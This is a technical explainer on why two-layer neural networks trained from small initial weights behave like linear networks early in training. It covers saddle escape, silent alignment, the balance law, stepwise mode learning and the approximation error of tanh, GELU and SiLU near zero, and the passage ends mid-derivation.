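# Linear networks as approximations of nonlinear networks trained from small initial weights

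## What is being compared: two-layer networks, linear networks and small weights

A neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs are close to known answers. The network applies a nonlinear function, called the activation, to its intermediate values. A network without an activation is called a linear network, and its output can only be a weighted sum of its inputs. If the weights start very close to zero, a network with an activation often trains for a while almost as though it had none. During that time, a linear network predicts how the error falls and how the weights change.

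The comparison matters because theorists can solve linear networks exactly, but not most nonlinear ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived formulas for the whole course of training in a linear network, given suitable data and starting weights. For nonlinear networks, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, survey many solvable toy models but find no general framework that covers them. Theorists have therefore borrowed results from the linear case. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that, as far as its authors know, all earlier theoretical work on stepwise training in deep nonlinear networks relied on an equivalence to deep linear ones. Results obtained this way apply only while the equivalence holds.

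### The network and its training equations

A two-layer network takes an input vector x and returns one number:

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + a_H σ(w_H·x)

Each of the H terms is a hidden unit, and H is the width of the network. Unit j has a vector of input weights w_j and a single output weight a_j. Its pre-activation is w_j·x, the input to the activation σ. Common activations are tanh, the ReLU (which returns u when u is positive and zero otherwise), and GELU and SiLU, which are smooth variants of the ReLU. All of them satisfy σ(0) = 0. The network has no bias terms (constants added to the pre-activations).

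The squared loss measures the error against the target y:

L = ½ E[(y − f(x))²]

Here E is the average over the data. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L fastest. In the limit of vanishing steps it becomes gradient flow, a differential equation in which every weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of L in that weight. For the two-layer network this gives

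da_j/dt = E[(y − f(x)) σ(w_j·x)]

dw_j/dt = a_j E[(y − f(x)) σ′(w_j·x) x]

The residual y − f(x) appears in both lines, and hidden units affect one another only through it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory of two-layer training on this point. An output weight grows when its unit's output correlates with the residual. The input weights move towards an average of the inputs, weighted by the residual and the slope σ′, at a speed proportional to a_j.

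### The linear network

Now replace the activation by the identity, σ(u) = u. Stack the vectors w_j as the rows of a matrix W1 and put the numbers a_j in a row W2. The network becomes

f(x) = W2W1x = v·x, with v = a_1w_1 + … + a_Hw_H

This is linear in x. The training equations, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, write in matrix form, simplify to

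da_j/dt = w_j·(β − Σv)

dw_j/dt = a_j (β − Σv)

The matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance of the inputs (assumed to have mean zero), and the vector β = E[yx] is the input-output correlation. The training dynamics of the linear network depend on the data only through Σ and β, whereas the averages for a nonlinear network involve the full joint distribution of x and y.

These equations are not linear in the weights. The vector v is a sum of products of two weights, and the second equation multiplies it by a third, so the right-hand sides contain cubic terms. Differentiating v and inserting the two equations shows what this does to the function itself:

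dv/dt = M (β − Σv), with M = (a_1² + … + a_H²) I + w_1w_1ᵀ + … + w_Hw_Hᵀ

Plain linear regression, which adjusts v directly by gradient flow, obeys the same equation with M equal to the identity matrix I. Both processes can stop at the least-squares fit, where Σv = β. In the linear network, however, M depends on the current weights. When the weights are tiny, M is tiny too, and the network changes v very slowly. As the weights grow, M grows and learning speeds up.

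The path that training takes can also change the solution it reaches. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied a simple linear network in which each regression coefficient is the difference of two squared weights, on data that many different coefficient vectors fit perfectly. From large starting weights, gradient flow finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as ordinary linear regression trained from zero would. From very small starting weights, it finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients. When the true rule uses only r of d inputs, this reduces the number of examples needed for good prediction from order d to order r log d. A linear network can therefore learn a different function from the one linear regression learns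 on the same data, even though both can represent the same functions.

### Linear is not linearised

A second kind of simplification goes by almost the same name. Collect all weights in one vector θ, with starting value θ₀, and keep only the first-order expansion of the network in θ:

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This is the linearised network, which is linear in the weights but usually as nonlinear in x as the original network. The linear network is instead linear in x and nonlinear in the weights. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) draws this contrast, and "linear" in its title refers to linearity in the weights.

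| Model | Linear in | Do the weights move? | Typical initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network, W2W1x | the input x only | Yes, to many times their starting size | Small random weights of scale ε |
| Linearised network | the weights only, as a rule | Very little, relative to their starting size, where it describes a real network well | Weights of order one, large width H, output divided by √H |
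| Linear regression, v·x | both | Yes, from zero to the least-squares fit | v = 0 |

Papers use "linear" and "linearised" inconsistently. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) use "linearized network" for the product of the weight matrices times a power of the activation's slope at zero, which is a linear network. In *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) use "linear regime" for the regime where the network linearised in its parameters is an accurate approximation. Simon and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by distinguishing linearisation in the data from linearisation in the parameters.

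The three models can learn at very different speeds. In an example with one input of unit variance, one hidden unit, the target y = x, and starting weights a = w = 0.001, regression from v = 0 gets halfway to the answer at time 0.7. The linear network gets there at about time 7, by the exact solution of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. Linearising that network around its starting weights freezes M at two millionths, which delays the halfway point to about time 350,000. So for small starting weights, the linearised network is a very poor approximation even of a network with no activation.

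### Small weights, saddle points and lazy training

Suppose that all weights are exactly zero. Both training equations then have zero on the right, the first because σ(0) = 0 and the second because a_j = 0, so gradient flow never leaves. To find out what sort of stationary point this is, write α for the slope of a smooth activation at zero, replace σ(u) by αu, and keep the lowest-order terms of the loss:

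L ≈ ½ E[y²] − α (a_1 w_1·β + … + a_H w_H·β)

Suppose w_1 points along β. Then a positive a_1 lowers the loss and a negative a_1 raises it, so the origin is a saddle point, a stationary point with both downhill and uphill directions. The argument requires β to be nonzero. The length of β, the signal strength Γ, sets the curvature, which is −αΓ in the steepest downhill direction. In linear networks with more than two layers, the saddle is flatter. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) point out in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that only the two-layer case has negative curvature at the origin, while in deeper networks the lower-order derivatives vanish there. The ReLU has a kink at zero and so no single slope α, but zero weights are still a stationary point.

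Small initialisation means starting near this saddle, with random weights of scale ε ≪ 1. The output is then of order ε² and the loss is close to ½ E[y²]. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the size of the other weights in its unit. This rate is of order ε, so the loss curve begins with a plateau. To fit the data, the weights must grow to many times their starting size.

That growth separates small initialisation from the best-known tractable regime of neural networks. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, observe that every smooth model stays close to its linearised version at the very beginning of training. They call training lazy if the two stay close until training stops. This happens when the loss can fall a long way before the gradient ∇f changes noticeably, and for the squared loss they give a sufficient condition:

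(distance from output to target) × (size of second derivatives of f) / (size of first derivatives of f)² ≪ 1

In a two-layer linear or ReLU network, the first derivatives shrink in proportion to the weights, but the second derivatives do not. Making the starting weights ten times smaller therefore makes the ratio about a hundred times larger. A small ratio is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, so a large ratio does not rule it out. In the simplest case, however, the calculation above shows that the linearised description fails badly.

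The alternative is feature-learning training, also called the rich or active regime, in which the hidden units adapt to the data. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on targets generated by another network with three hidden units. The trained network's hidden units turned towards the directions of those three units when the initial weights were small and barely moved when they were large, though the training loss came close to zero in both cases. In a version with 100 input dimensions, the error on new data grew with the initial scale. Luo and colleagues found the same division with 1,000 hidden ReLU units and four training points. The final weights were very near the initial ones under the scaling in the linearised row of the table, while the active units gathered around a few directions at a much smaller scale.

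Whether starting weights count as small depends on the network's width, because many small weights can add up to a large output. Jacot and colleagues let the variance of each starting weight in a linear network shrink as H^(−γ) and measured the distances to the nearest saddle and the nearest global minimum of the loss. For γ below 1, a wide network starts close to a minimum and far from every saddle, which is the lazy case. For γ above 1, it starts close to a saddle and at a distance of order one from any minimum. At γ = 1, neither distance shrinks or grows with width. A linear network can therefore also train lazily, in which case M stays close to a fixed multiple of the identity and the network only performs linear regression at a different speed.

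According to Rawal and DeWeese, while a smooth nonlinear network that started from small weights is leaving the saddle, its pre-activations stay in the range where the activation is nearly linear, but its small weights change by an amount comparable to their initial size. The network is therefore close to linear in x and far from lazy, which makes a linear network the natural comparison.

### What it means for the approximation to hold

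The slope α of a smooth activation at zero need not be 1, so the network's linear counterpart is αW2W1x. Multiplying all the weights by √α turns this into an ordinary linear network that trains α times as fast. A fair comparison therefore allows a fixed rescaling of weights and time. Even with this rescaling, "the network behaves like a linear network" can mean four different things.

- **Same loss curve.** The two losses agree at every time up to some time T.
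- **Same function.** The outputs agree, so that the average of (f(x) − f_lin(x))² over the data stays small, where f_lin is the linear network's output.
- **Same weights up to rescaling.** The difference between the weights, after multiplication by a constant, is small relative to the weights themselves.
- **Same order of learning.** Both networks pick up the parts of the task in the same sequence, though perhaps at different times.

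Two networks that compute the same function have the same loss, but networks can also have the same loss while making different errors. Networks can compute the same function with different weights, since doubling a_j and halving w_j in a linear network leaves its output unchanged. A linear and a nonlinear network with equal weights are guaranteed to have nearly equal outputs only while the pre-activations are small enough for the activation function to be approximately linear. For certain symmetric data sets and starting weights, Zhang and colleagues proved that the first three kinds of agreement hold together for ReLU networks, with the ReLU network training half as fast as the linear one and having weights √2 times as large.

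Order of learning is the loosest criterion, and it is meaningful mainly for networks with several outputs. In these networks the input-output correlation is a matrix, and its singular value decomposition splits it into modes, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern. Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network on 32 mutually orthogonal inputs and found that it learned the modes one after another, much as their formulas for the linear network predict. They warned that the match probably depends on the problem. Their task favoured a match because a linear map can fit any labels on 32 orthogonal inputs exactly, so nonlinearity could not improve the tanh network's fit to the training data.

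The four kinds of agreement can fail at different times. On the first plateau, the two networks have similar losses even if their weights point in unrelated directions, because any network with tiny weights has a loss near ½ E[y²]. During the steep drop that follows, a slight delay in one network makes the losses at a given moment very different, although both networks may be passing through the same functions in the same order. If we claim that the approximation lasts until time T, we therefore need to specify which quantity agrees, and whether the error is absolute or relative to an output that is itself close to zero.

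## How a two-layer linear network learns from small weights

When a linear network starts from small weights, its hidden units turn towards the signal direction β long before its output changes visibly. The time they take to turn does not depend on the starting scale ε, but the length of the first loss plateau grows like log(1/ε). Both results follow from the network's training equations, da_j/dt = w_j·(β − Σv) and dw_j/dt = a_j(β − Σv).

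### Growth along the signal

At the start, v is of order ε², so Σv is negligible beside β. Without that term, the equations become

da_j/dt ≈ w_j·β

dw_j/dt ≈ a_j β

These equations are linear in the weights, and each hidden unit now evolves independently of the others. The neglected terms are of order ε³, and the remaining terms are of order ε.

Let b be the unit vector along β, so that β = Γb, and let p_j = w_j·b be the component of w_j along the signal. The rest of w_j, at right angles to β, does not change at all. The two remaining numbers obey da_j/dt = Γp_j and dp_j/dt = Γa_j. Adding and subtracting these equations gives

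a_j + p_j = (a_j(0) + p_j(0)) e^(Γt)

a_j − p_j = (a_j(0) − p_j(0)) e^(−Γt)

The sum a_j + p_j grows exponentially and the difference a_j − p_j decays. After a few multiples of 1/Γ, a_j and p_j are nearly equal, and both are close to half of (a_j(0) + p_j(0)) e^(Γt). The part of w_j perpendicular to b has stayed at its starting size, so w_j is now close to a_j b. A unit whose starting sum is negative gets a negative output weight and an input vector along −β, but the product a_jw_j still points along β. All rows of W1 are then nearly multiples of b, so W1 is close to rank one.

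For example, a network might have 100 inputs of unit variance, 100 hidden units, Γ = 1 and independent Gaussian initial weights with standard deviation ε = 10⁻⁵. Because each w_j starts as a random vector in 100 dimensions, it is usually almost perpendicular to β at first. By time 5, e^(Γt) is about 148, and a typical w_j makes an angle of about 5 degrees with the line through β. But v has reached only about 0.01 per cent of its final length, so the loss has barely changed.

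Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this phenomenon silent alignment. In their analysis, the weights align on a timescale of 1/s, where s is the signal strength, and fitting begins at a time of order (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ² sets the variance of the starting weights. The gap between these times grows only logarithmically as σ² shrinks, so squaring the starting scale, for example from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, roughly doubles the length of the plateau and leaves the alignment time unchanged.

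They tracked the alignment with the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the weight gradients of f at two inputs. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output on the other. For the linear network it equals xᵀMx′, where M is the matrix that sets the learning speed in dv/dt = M(β − Σv). Alignment gives M the form A(I + bbᵀ), where A is the sum of the squared output weights. If the inputs are white (uncorrelated and of unit variance), M then changes only because A grows.

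Atanasov and colleagues saw the same separation in a two-layer ReLU network, whose hidden units also undergo an early alignment. They trained it on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment with the labels settled at about time 50, while its size and the loss began to change at about time 300. During such a plateau, the loss is a poor guide to what the network has learned, because v is tiny but already points along β. A classifier that uses only the sign of v·x may therefore be accurate before the loss falls.

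### Correlated inputs make the weights turn again

The early equations contain β but not the input covariance Σ, so the weights align with β whether or not the inputs are white. But the linear solution is Σ⁻¹β, which generally points in another direction.

Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 1 and 4, and the target is y = x₁ + x₂. Then β = (1, 4), while the linear solution is (1, 1). During the plateau, the weights turn towards (1, 4), because the second input varies more and so correlates more strongly with the target. Later, while the loss is falling, they turn another 31 degrees to reach the solution.

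For this reason, Atanasov and colleagues restrict strict silent alignment, in which all turning ends before the loss falls, to data that are white or nearly so. They tested this restriction on two-layer ReLU networks using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images whitened to different degrees. The kernel's alignment kept changing for longer when the data's variances in different directions were more unequal. Late turning in a nonlinear network trained on raw data is therefore not by itself evidence that the activation function has started to matter, since a linear network shows it too.

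### The balance law

The exponential solution holds only while the output is small. A second argument shows that the weights keep their simple structure after that. Write g for the vector β − Σv, and compute how the products of weights change for any two hidden units j and k:

d(a_ja_k)/dt = a_k (w_j·g) + a_j (w_k·g)

d(w_j·w_k)/dt = a_j (w_k·g) + a_k (w_j·g)

The right-hand sides are equal, so a_ja_k − w_j·w_k never changes. In matrix form,

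W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ = constant

This is the balance law, and weights are called balanced when the constant is zero. The derivation doesn't assume small weights or white inputs, so the law holds throughout training under gradient flow. Saxe and colleagues trace its one-dimensional form to a symmetry of the network, in which enlarging one layer's weight and shrinking the other's can leave the output unchanged. Continuous symmetries of this kind produce conserved quantities.

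When the initial weights are of order ε, the constant difference W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2 is of order ε². Once the weights have grown, this difference is small compared with either matrix, so W1W1ᵀ ≈ W2ᵀW2. With one output, W2 is a single row, so W2ᵀW2 has rank one and W1 must be close to rank one as well. The diagonal entries give a_j² ≈ ‖w_j‖², so the magnitude of each unit's output weight is about equal to the length of its input weight vector. Random weights are almost never exactly balanced, meaning that the difference is almost never zero, and Jacot and colleagues point out that only the limiting paths as ε → 0 are exactly balanced.

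How small ε must be for near balance depends on the size of the network. With 100 inputs and ε = 10⁻³, the squared length of w_j is about 10⁻⁴ at the start. If 100 hidden units together fit a signal with Γ = 1 and white inputs, the average a_j² at the end of training is 0.01, so the leftover imbalance is about one per cent. More units would make each unit's final weights smaller and the relative imbalance larger.

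The balance law fixes the rank of W1 but not the direction of its rows. With correlated inputs, W1 remains close to a column of output weights times one row vector, and that row vector turns during training. With white inputs, the row vector settles in the direction of b during the plateau.

### The sigmoidal learning curve

For white inputs and balanced, aligned weights, the whole network reduces to one number. Insert w_j = a_jb into the formula for v. The result is v = ub, where u is the sum of the squared output weights. Each output weight obeys da_j/dt = a_j(Γ − u), and therefore

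du/dt = 2u(Γ − u)

With several outputs, each mode obeys the same equation with its own singular value s in place of Γ, provided that different modes use perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues derived this equation,

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and its solution, which for a starting value u₀ is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. While u is small, it grows like e^(2st), at twice the rate of the individual weights because it is a product of two of them. Growth slows as u approaches s, and the mode's contribution to the loss, ½(s − u)², goes to zero. Setting u = s/2 gives the half-learning time

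t_half = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the mode with s = 1 is half learned at about time 6.9, as in the earlier example with one hidden unit, and the mode with s = 0.5 at about 13.1. At time 6.9, the weaker mode has reached only 0.001, or 0.2 per cent of its final value.

The rise itself is much less sensitive to the start. A mode needs a time of ln(81)/2s, or about 2.2/s, to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength, and u₀ does not appear in this formula. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the waiting times but leave the drops as steep as before:

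| Starting value u₀ | Half-time, s = 1 | Half-time, s = 0.5 | Gap between half-times | From 90% of the first mode to 10% of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 | the rises overlap |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 13.8 | 26.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 |

For small u₀, the gap is roughly ½(1/s₂ − 1/s₁) ln(1/u₀), where s₁ is the larger singular value. Two modes of different strength always separate if the weights start small enough, but the required weights can be extremely small. For modes of strength 1 and 0.99, the gap is as long as a single rise only when u₀ is near 10⁻¹⁹⁰.

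The formula assumes a balanced, aligned start, which a random start is not. For a single output, the early solution gives the sum of the squared output weights after alignment as e^(2Γt) times a quarter of the sum of all (a_j(0) + p_j(0))². Gaussian weights of scale ε therefore behave like a balanced start with u₀ ≈ Hε²/2. The half-learning time is then close to (1/Γ) ln(1/ε), with a correction that depends only on the logarithms of H and Γ. Doubling the width shortens the plateau by about 0.35/Γ.

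This agrees with simulations in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025), where extra width had little effect on the loss curves of linear networks. Once aligned, all hidden units grow at the same relative rate, so none outgrows the others. In networks whose units depend quadratically on their input weights, however, the unit with the largest starting weights outgrows the rest, and wider networks learn faster.

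With several outputs, a random start also makes the modes overlap initially in the hidden layer, and the training equations contain terms that push overlapping modes apart. Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks from small random weights and found that this competition between modes delays learning relative to the formula, though the sigmoids remained a good approximation.

### Several outputs: from saddle to saddle

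With several outputs, each hidden unit has a vector of output weights a_j. The correlation matrix B = E[yxᵀ] is a sum of modes, s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + …, with output patterns q_k and input patterns r_k. While the weights are near zero, q_k·a_j + r_k·w_j grows like e^(s_k t), so every mode grows from the beginning, each at its own rate s_k.

The strongest mode reaches order one at a time of about (1/s₁) ln(1/ε). By then, the weights along the second mode have grown from ε to

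ε · e^(s₂t) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

Zhang and colleagues prove this bound for everything outside the leading mode, with Gaussian starting weights and the early linear equations. The quality of the alignment thus depends on the ratio of the singular values, s₂/s₁. With a ratio of 0.5 and ε = 10⁻³, the leftover weights are about 0.03. With a ratio of 0.9 and the same ε, they are about 0.5, and reducing them to 0.03 would require ε = 10⁻¹⁵.

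If the leftover is small, the network fits the first mode almost as if the others did not exist. Zhang and colleagues explain why the weights stay close to rank one even after the linear equations stop being accurate. In a linear network, gradient flow exactly preserves any linear dependence among the hidden units' weights, so weights that start at rank one stay at rank one. Weights that start nearly rank one stay close to a rank-one path until they are near its end, where W₂W₁ = s₁q₁r₁ᵀ.

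For white inputs, that endpoint is a stationary point. The error B − W2W1 has no component along r₁, and all input vectors w_j lie along r₁, so the gradient vanishes. The endpoint is also a saddle, because small weights along the second mode would still lower the loss. The earlier argument applies again, with the remaining error in place of B. The second mode keeps growing exponentially from its small value while the loss stays flat, until the mode is large enough to reduce the loss noticeably.

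Training therefore alternates between plateaus that last on the order of log(1/ε) and drops in the loss whose duration does not depend on ε. The plateau between the first two drops lasts about (1/s₂ − 1/s₁) ln(1/ε). As ε goes to zero, the loss plotted against t/log(1/ε) approaches a staircase. Modes with equal singular values have no plateau between them, and if all the singular values are equal, only the first plateau remains. A network with one output has only one mode, so its loss has one plateau and one main drop. Strongly correlated inputs can add a slow tail after that drop, but the network has no further saddle to escape.

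Saxe and colleagues described plateaus and rapid transitions for specially chosen starting weights. Jacot and colleagues gave the saddle-to-saddle account for random starting weights and a general convex cost rather than the squared loss. They proved that if the largest singular value of the cost's gradient at zero is unique, gradient flow from vanishingly small weights follows a path from the origin to a saddle of rank one. Along this path the network behaves like one with a single hidden unit. If time is measured from when the weights reach a fixed small size, the path converges as ε → 0, which makes precise the claim that the drop has a fixed duration.

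They only conjectured what happens at the later saddles. A two-layer network with random starting weights almost certainly leaves the origin in a generic direction, but it could in principle reach the next saddle along an exceptional direction with no downhill component. If the conjecture holds, training from vanishingly small weights amounts to a greedy search that fits the best rank-one solution, then adds one rank at a time until the fit is perfect. For white inputs and suitable starting weights, an exact solution of the training equations proves the full sequence.

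In *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) find a related pattern in the network of squared weights that Woodworth and colleagues studied. Training from small weights begins with a plateau, followed by a descent on a timescale of log(1/ε) during which the network learns the coefficients one by one. With unlimited data and no regularisation, each coefficient w with target w* > 0 follows dw/dt ≈ w(w* − w) once it exceeds its starting scale, so its growth curve is again a sigmoid.

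The logarithmic dependence on ε is specific to two layers. In a linear network with L > 2 layers, Jacot and colleagues find an escape time of order ε^(−(L−2)), because the saddle at the origin is flatter. Atanasov and colleagues find that in these deeper networks the alignment time scales with ε in the same way as the learning time. In their simulations, alignment still came first, but reducing ε no longer increased the separation between the two times.

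### Silent alignment with a large number of modes

The staircase description assumes a limited number of well-separated modes. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (October 2026), Martin, Bach and Biroli analysed the case where the number of modes grows with the size of the network. In their setting, the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs go to infinity in fixed proportion, with fewer hidden units than inputs. The number of nonzero singular values of B grows at the same rate, and these values fill a continuous range that stays away from zero.

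The analysis also requires white inputs, output weights that start at zero, and random input vectors w_j that start mutually perpendicular and of equal length √(2ρ), so that ρ plays the role of ε². The balance law then fixes the difference between the two layers at 2ρ times the identity matrix, which makes an exact solution possible. Kenji Fukumizu found this solution for balanced weights in 1998, and later authors extended it to this form of imbalance. Martin and colleagues combine it with random matrix theory to compute, at every time, the distribution of the network's singular values and the distance between the subspace the network currently uses and its final one.

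For small ρ they find the same two stages. As ρ → 0, the loss and the prediction at any fixed time remain at their initial values, while the singular directions of the prediction are already turning towards those of B. How fast they turn depends on the width. If the network has more hidden units than B has nonzero singular values, the squared distance to the final subspace falls exponentially, up to a factor that is a power of t, at a rate set by the smallest nonzero singular value. With fewer hidden units, the network can keep only the strongest modes. The singular values just above and just below the cutoff are then almost equal, so the network separates them slowly and the squared distance falls only like 1/t.

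The second stage occurs at times proportional to log(1/ρ). Until the network runs out of hidden units, by time t = c log(1/ρ) it has learned the singular values above 1/(2c) and almost nothing of those below. This matches the half-learning time of a single mode with u₀ of order ρ. Because neighbouring singular values lie arbitrarily close together, the network learns the modes continuously from strongest to weakest, and the loss falls smoothly rather than in separate steps. In the limit, the excess loss comes entirely from singular values the network has not yet learned, and none comes from misaligned directions.

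Earlier work by Lampinen and Ganguli had found such a front for weights already aligned with the data. Martin and colleagues derive it from random input weights, so their theory also covers how the weights become aligned. The theory also shows that a smooth loss curve does not rule out mode-by-mode learning, since the curve has no visible steps when a network has many closely spaced modes. Their simulations with 500 inputs follow the predicted curves closely. In one comparison they set ρ to 10⁻⁴⁰, but log(1/ρ) is still only 92, so the two stages separate slowly as ρ decreases.

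The theorems take the network's size to infinity before taking ρ to zero. They describe how the network fits the training data; predictions about new data would also need a model of signal and noise. Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment to still occur when the inputs are not white, because the covariance drops out of the equations at that stage. They make no such prediction for the later stage. With correlated inputs, Σ and B generally have different singular directions, so the spectrum of B no longer determines the order of learning in advance, and that order may depend on the path the weights take.

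## Why smooth activations look linear near zero, and how large the error is

A smooth activation is close to a straight line near zero, so a network that uses one computes and trains almost like a linear network while its pre-activations are small. How small they must be depends on the first nonlinear term in the activation's Taylor expansion. The network's width affects how large they become during training, and a wide network can fit the whole linear solution while they stay in the nearly linear range.

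### Expanding the activation

Near zero, a smooth activation with σ(0) = 0 has the expansion

σ(u) = αu + c_q u^q + higher terms

Here α is the slope at zero, and q, the first nonlinear order, is the power of the first term after the linear one. For tanh, α = 1, q = 3 and c_3 = −1/3. Inserting the expansion into the output gives

f(x) = α v·x + c_q [a_1 (w_1·x)^q + … + a_H (w_H·x)^q] + …

with v = a_1w_1 + … + a_Hw_H as before. Write r for the residual y − f(x). The training equations become

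da_j/dt = α E[r (w_j·x)] + c_q E[r (w_j·x)^q] + …

dw_j/dt = α a_j E[r x] + q c_q a_j E[r (w_j·x)^(q−1) x] + …

Dropping every term that contains c_q, including the ones inside r, leaves

da_j/dt = α w_j·(β − αΣv)

dw_j/dt = α a_j (β − αΣv)

These are the training equations of αW2W1x, the network's linear counterpart. For GELU and SiLU, α is 1/2.

If all weights have size ε and the inputs are of order one, the linear part of the output is of order ε² and the first correction is of order ε^(q+1). The relative error is therefore of order ε^(q−1), which is ε² for tanh and ε for GELU and SiLU. Rawal and DeWeese's error bounds contain the scale of the pre-activations to the same power, q − 1. The slope departs from α faster than the output departs from αu, because differentiating u^q brings down a factor of q. For tanh, the relative error is about u²/3 in the value and u² in the slope. The equation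 for the input weights contains the slope, so it becomes inaccurate first.

The balance law becomes approximate too. In a linear network, a_j² − ‖w_j‖² never changes. With an activation, the training equations give

d(a_j² − ‖w_j‖²)/dt = 2a_j E[r (σ(u_j) − u_jσ′(u_j))], where u_j = w_j·x

The linear terms in the inner bracket cancel, so the bracket starts at order u^q. For tanh, the bracket is about ⅔u³. Rawal and DeWeese derive the general form of this identity for any number of layers and any differentiable loss. They call uσ′(u) − σ(u) the homogeneity defect.

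In *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the same expansion to networks whose output weights start at scale ν and input weights at scale ε. The condition ε ≪ 1 keeps the activation in its linear range, and νε ≪ 1/H keeps the sum of H terms in the output small, so that the residual stays close to y. Together, these conditions reduce training to the early growth equations of a linear network. Approximating the network by a linear one requires only small pre-activations, so the approximation can remain accurate after the output has become large.

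Chen and colleagues prove that, if the starting scale shrinks fast enough with the width, the input weights grow to many times their starting size while turning towards the line through β. Wide networks with a smooth activation therefore show the same early alignment as linear networks. Chen and colleagues also trained tanh networks with 50,000 to 1.6 million hidden units. When both layers started at the same scale, the time at which the alignment peaked grew linearly with the logarithm of the width. The starting scale was a power of the width, so this is the familiar logarithmic dependence on ε.

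### Which activations have a linear phase

The argument requires an activation that is smooth at zero, with value zero and a nonzero slope there. Tanh, GELU and SiLU all qualify. GELU is u times the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, which expands as u/2 + 0.40u² + … near zero. SiLU is u times the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which expands as u/2 + u²/4 + …. The first nonlinear term is quadratic in both GELU and SiLU, so q = 2.

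The logistic sigmoid does not qualify, because it equals 1/2 at zero. Each hidden unit then adds a_j/2 to the output for every input. If all weights are zero, the output weights change at the rate ½E[y], so the origin is not a stationary point unless the target averages to zero. Subtracting 1/2 fixes this and gives ½ tanh(u/2), which has slope 1/4 at zero and q = 3. Chen and colleagues similarly adjust the softplus function log(1 + e^u), subtracting log 2 and doubling the result to give it slope 1 at zero.

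An activation with zero slope at zero has no linear phase at all. An example is u tanh u, which is close to u² for small u. To leading order, its training equations are

da_j/dt = w_j·Dw_j

dw_j/dt = 2a_j Dw_j, with D = E[yxxᵀ]

The vector β no longer appears in the equations, and the weights' evolution depends instead on the second-order correlations in D. The right-hand sides are quadratic in the weights, so growth from scale ε takes time of order 1/ε rather than log(1/ε). Since u tanh u is even, a bias-free network with this activation satisfies f(x) = f(−x), so the only linear function it can represent is zero, whatever the size of its weights.

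Chen and colleagues classify activations by their multiplicity, the order of the first nonzero derivative at zero. It is 1 for tanh and SiLU and 2 for u tanh u. The multiplicity affects the directions in which hidden units gather, which is called condensation. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) gives an example where tanh units gathered along one pair of opposite directions and u tanh u units along two pairs. The leading-order equations suggest why. With tanh, every unit turns towards β or −β. With u tanh u, units with positive output weights turn towards the eigenvector of D with the largest eigenvalue, and units with negative output weights turn towards the one with the smallest. Units can turn towards either sign of an eigenvector, so there are two pairs of directions when D has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

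ReLU networks have no linear range around zero, however small the weights. Multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so its kink matters as much for weights of size 10⁻⁶ as for weights of size 1. When ReLU networks do behave like linear networks, the cause is symmetry in the data and the weights rather than small pre-activations.

### The error at a given pre-activation

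The table lists the error of the straight line αu as a percentage of αu, and the error of the constant slope α as a percentage of α.

| Pre-activation u | tanh, value | tanh, slope | GELU, value | GELU, slope | SiLU, value | SiLU, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 1% | 8% | 16% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 21% | 38% | 73% | 24% | 48% |
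| 1 | 24% | 58% | 68% | 117% | 46% | 86% |

For negative u, the errors have the same size. The error stays within one per cent of the value for pre-activations up to about 0.17 for tanh, but only up to about 0.013 for GELU. A single GELU or SiLU unit therefore needs far smaller pre-activations than a tanh unit, but a whole network may not, because errors of different units can cancel in the output.

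Part of the error for tanh is also harmless. Suppose the pre-activations are Gaussian with standard deviation δ. Then the cubic term splits into two pieces:

−u³/3 = −δ²u − (u³ − 3δ²u)/3

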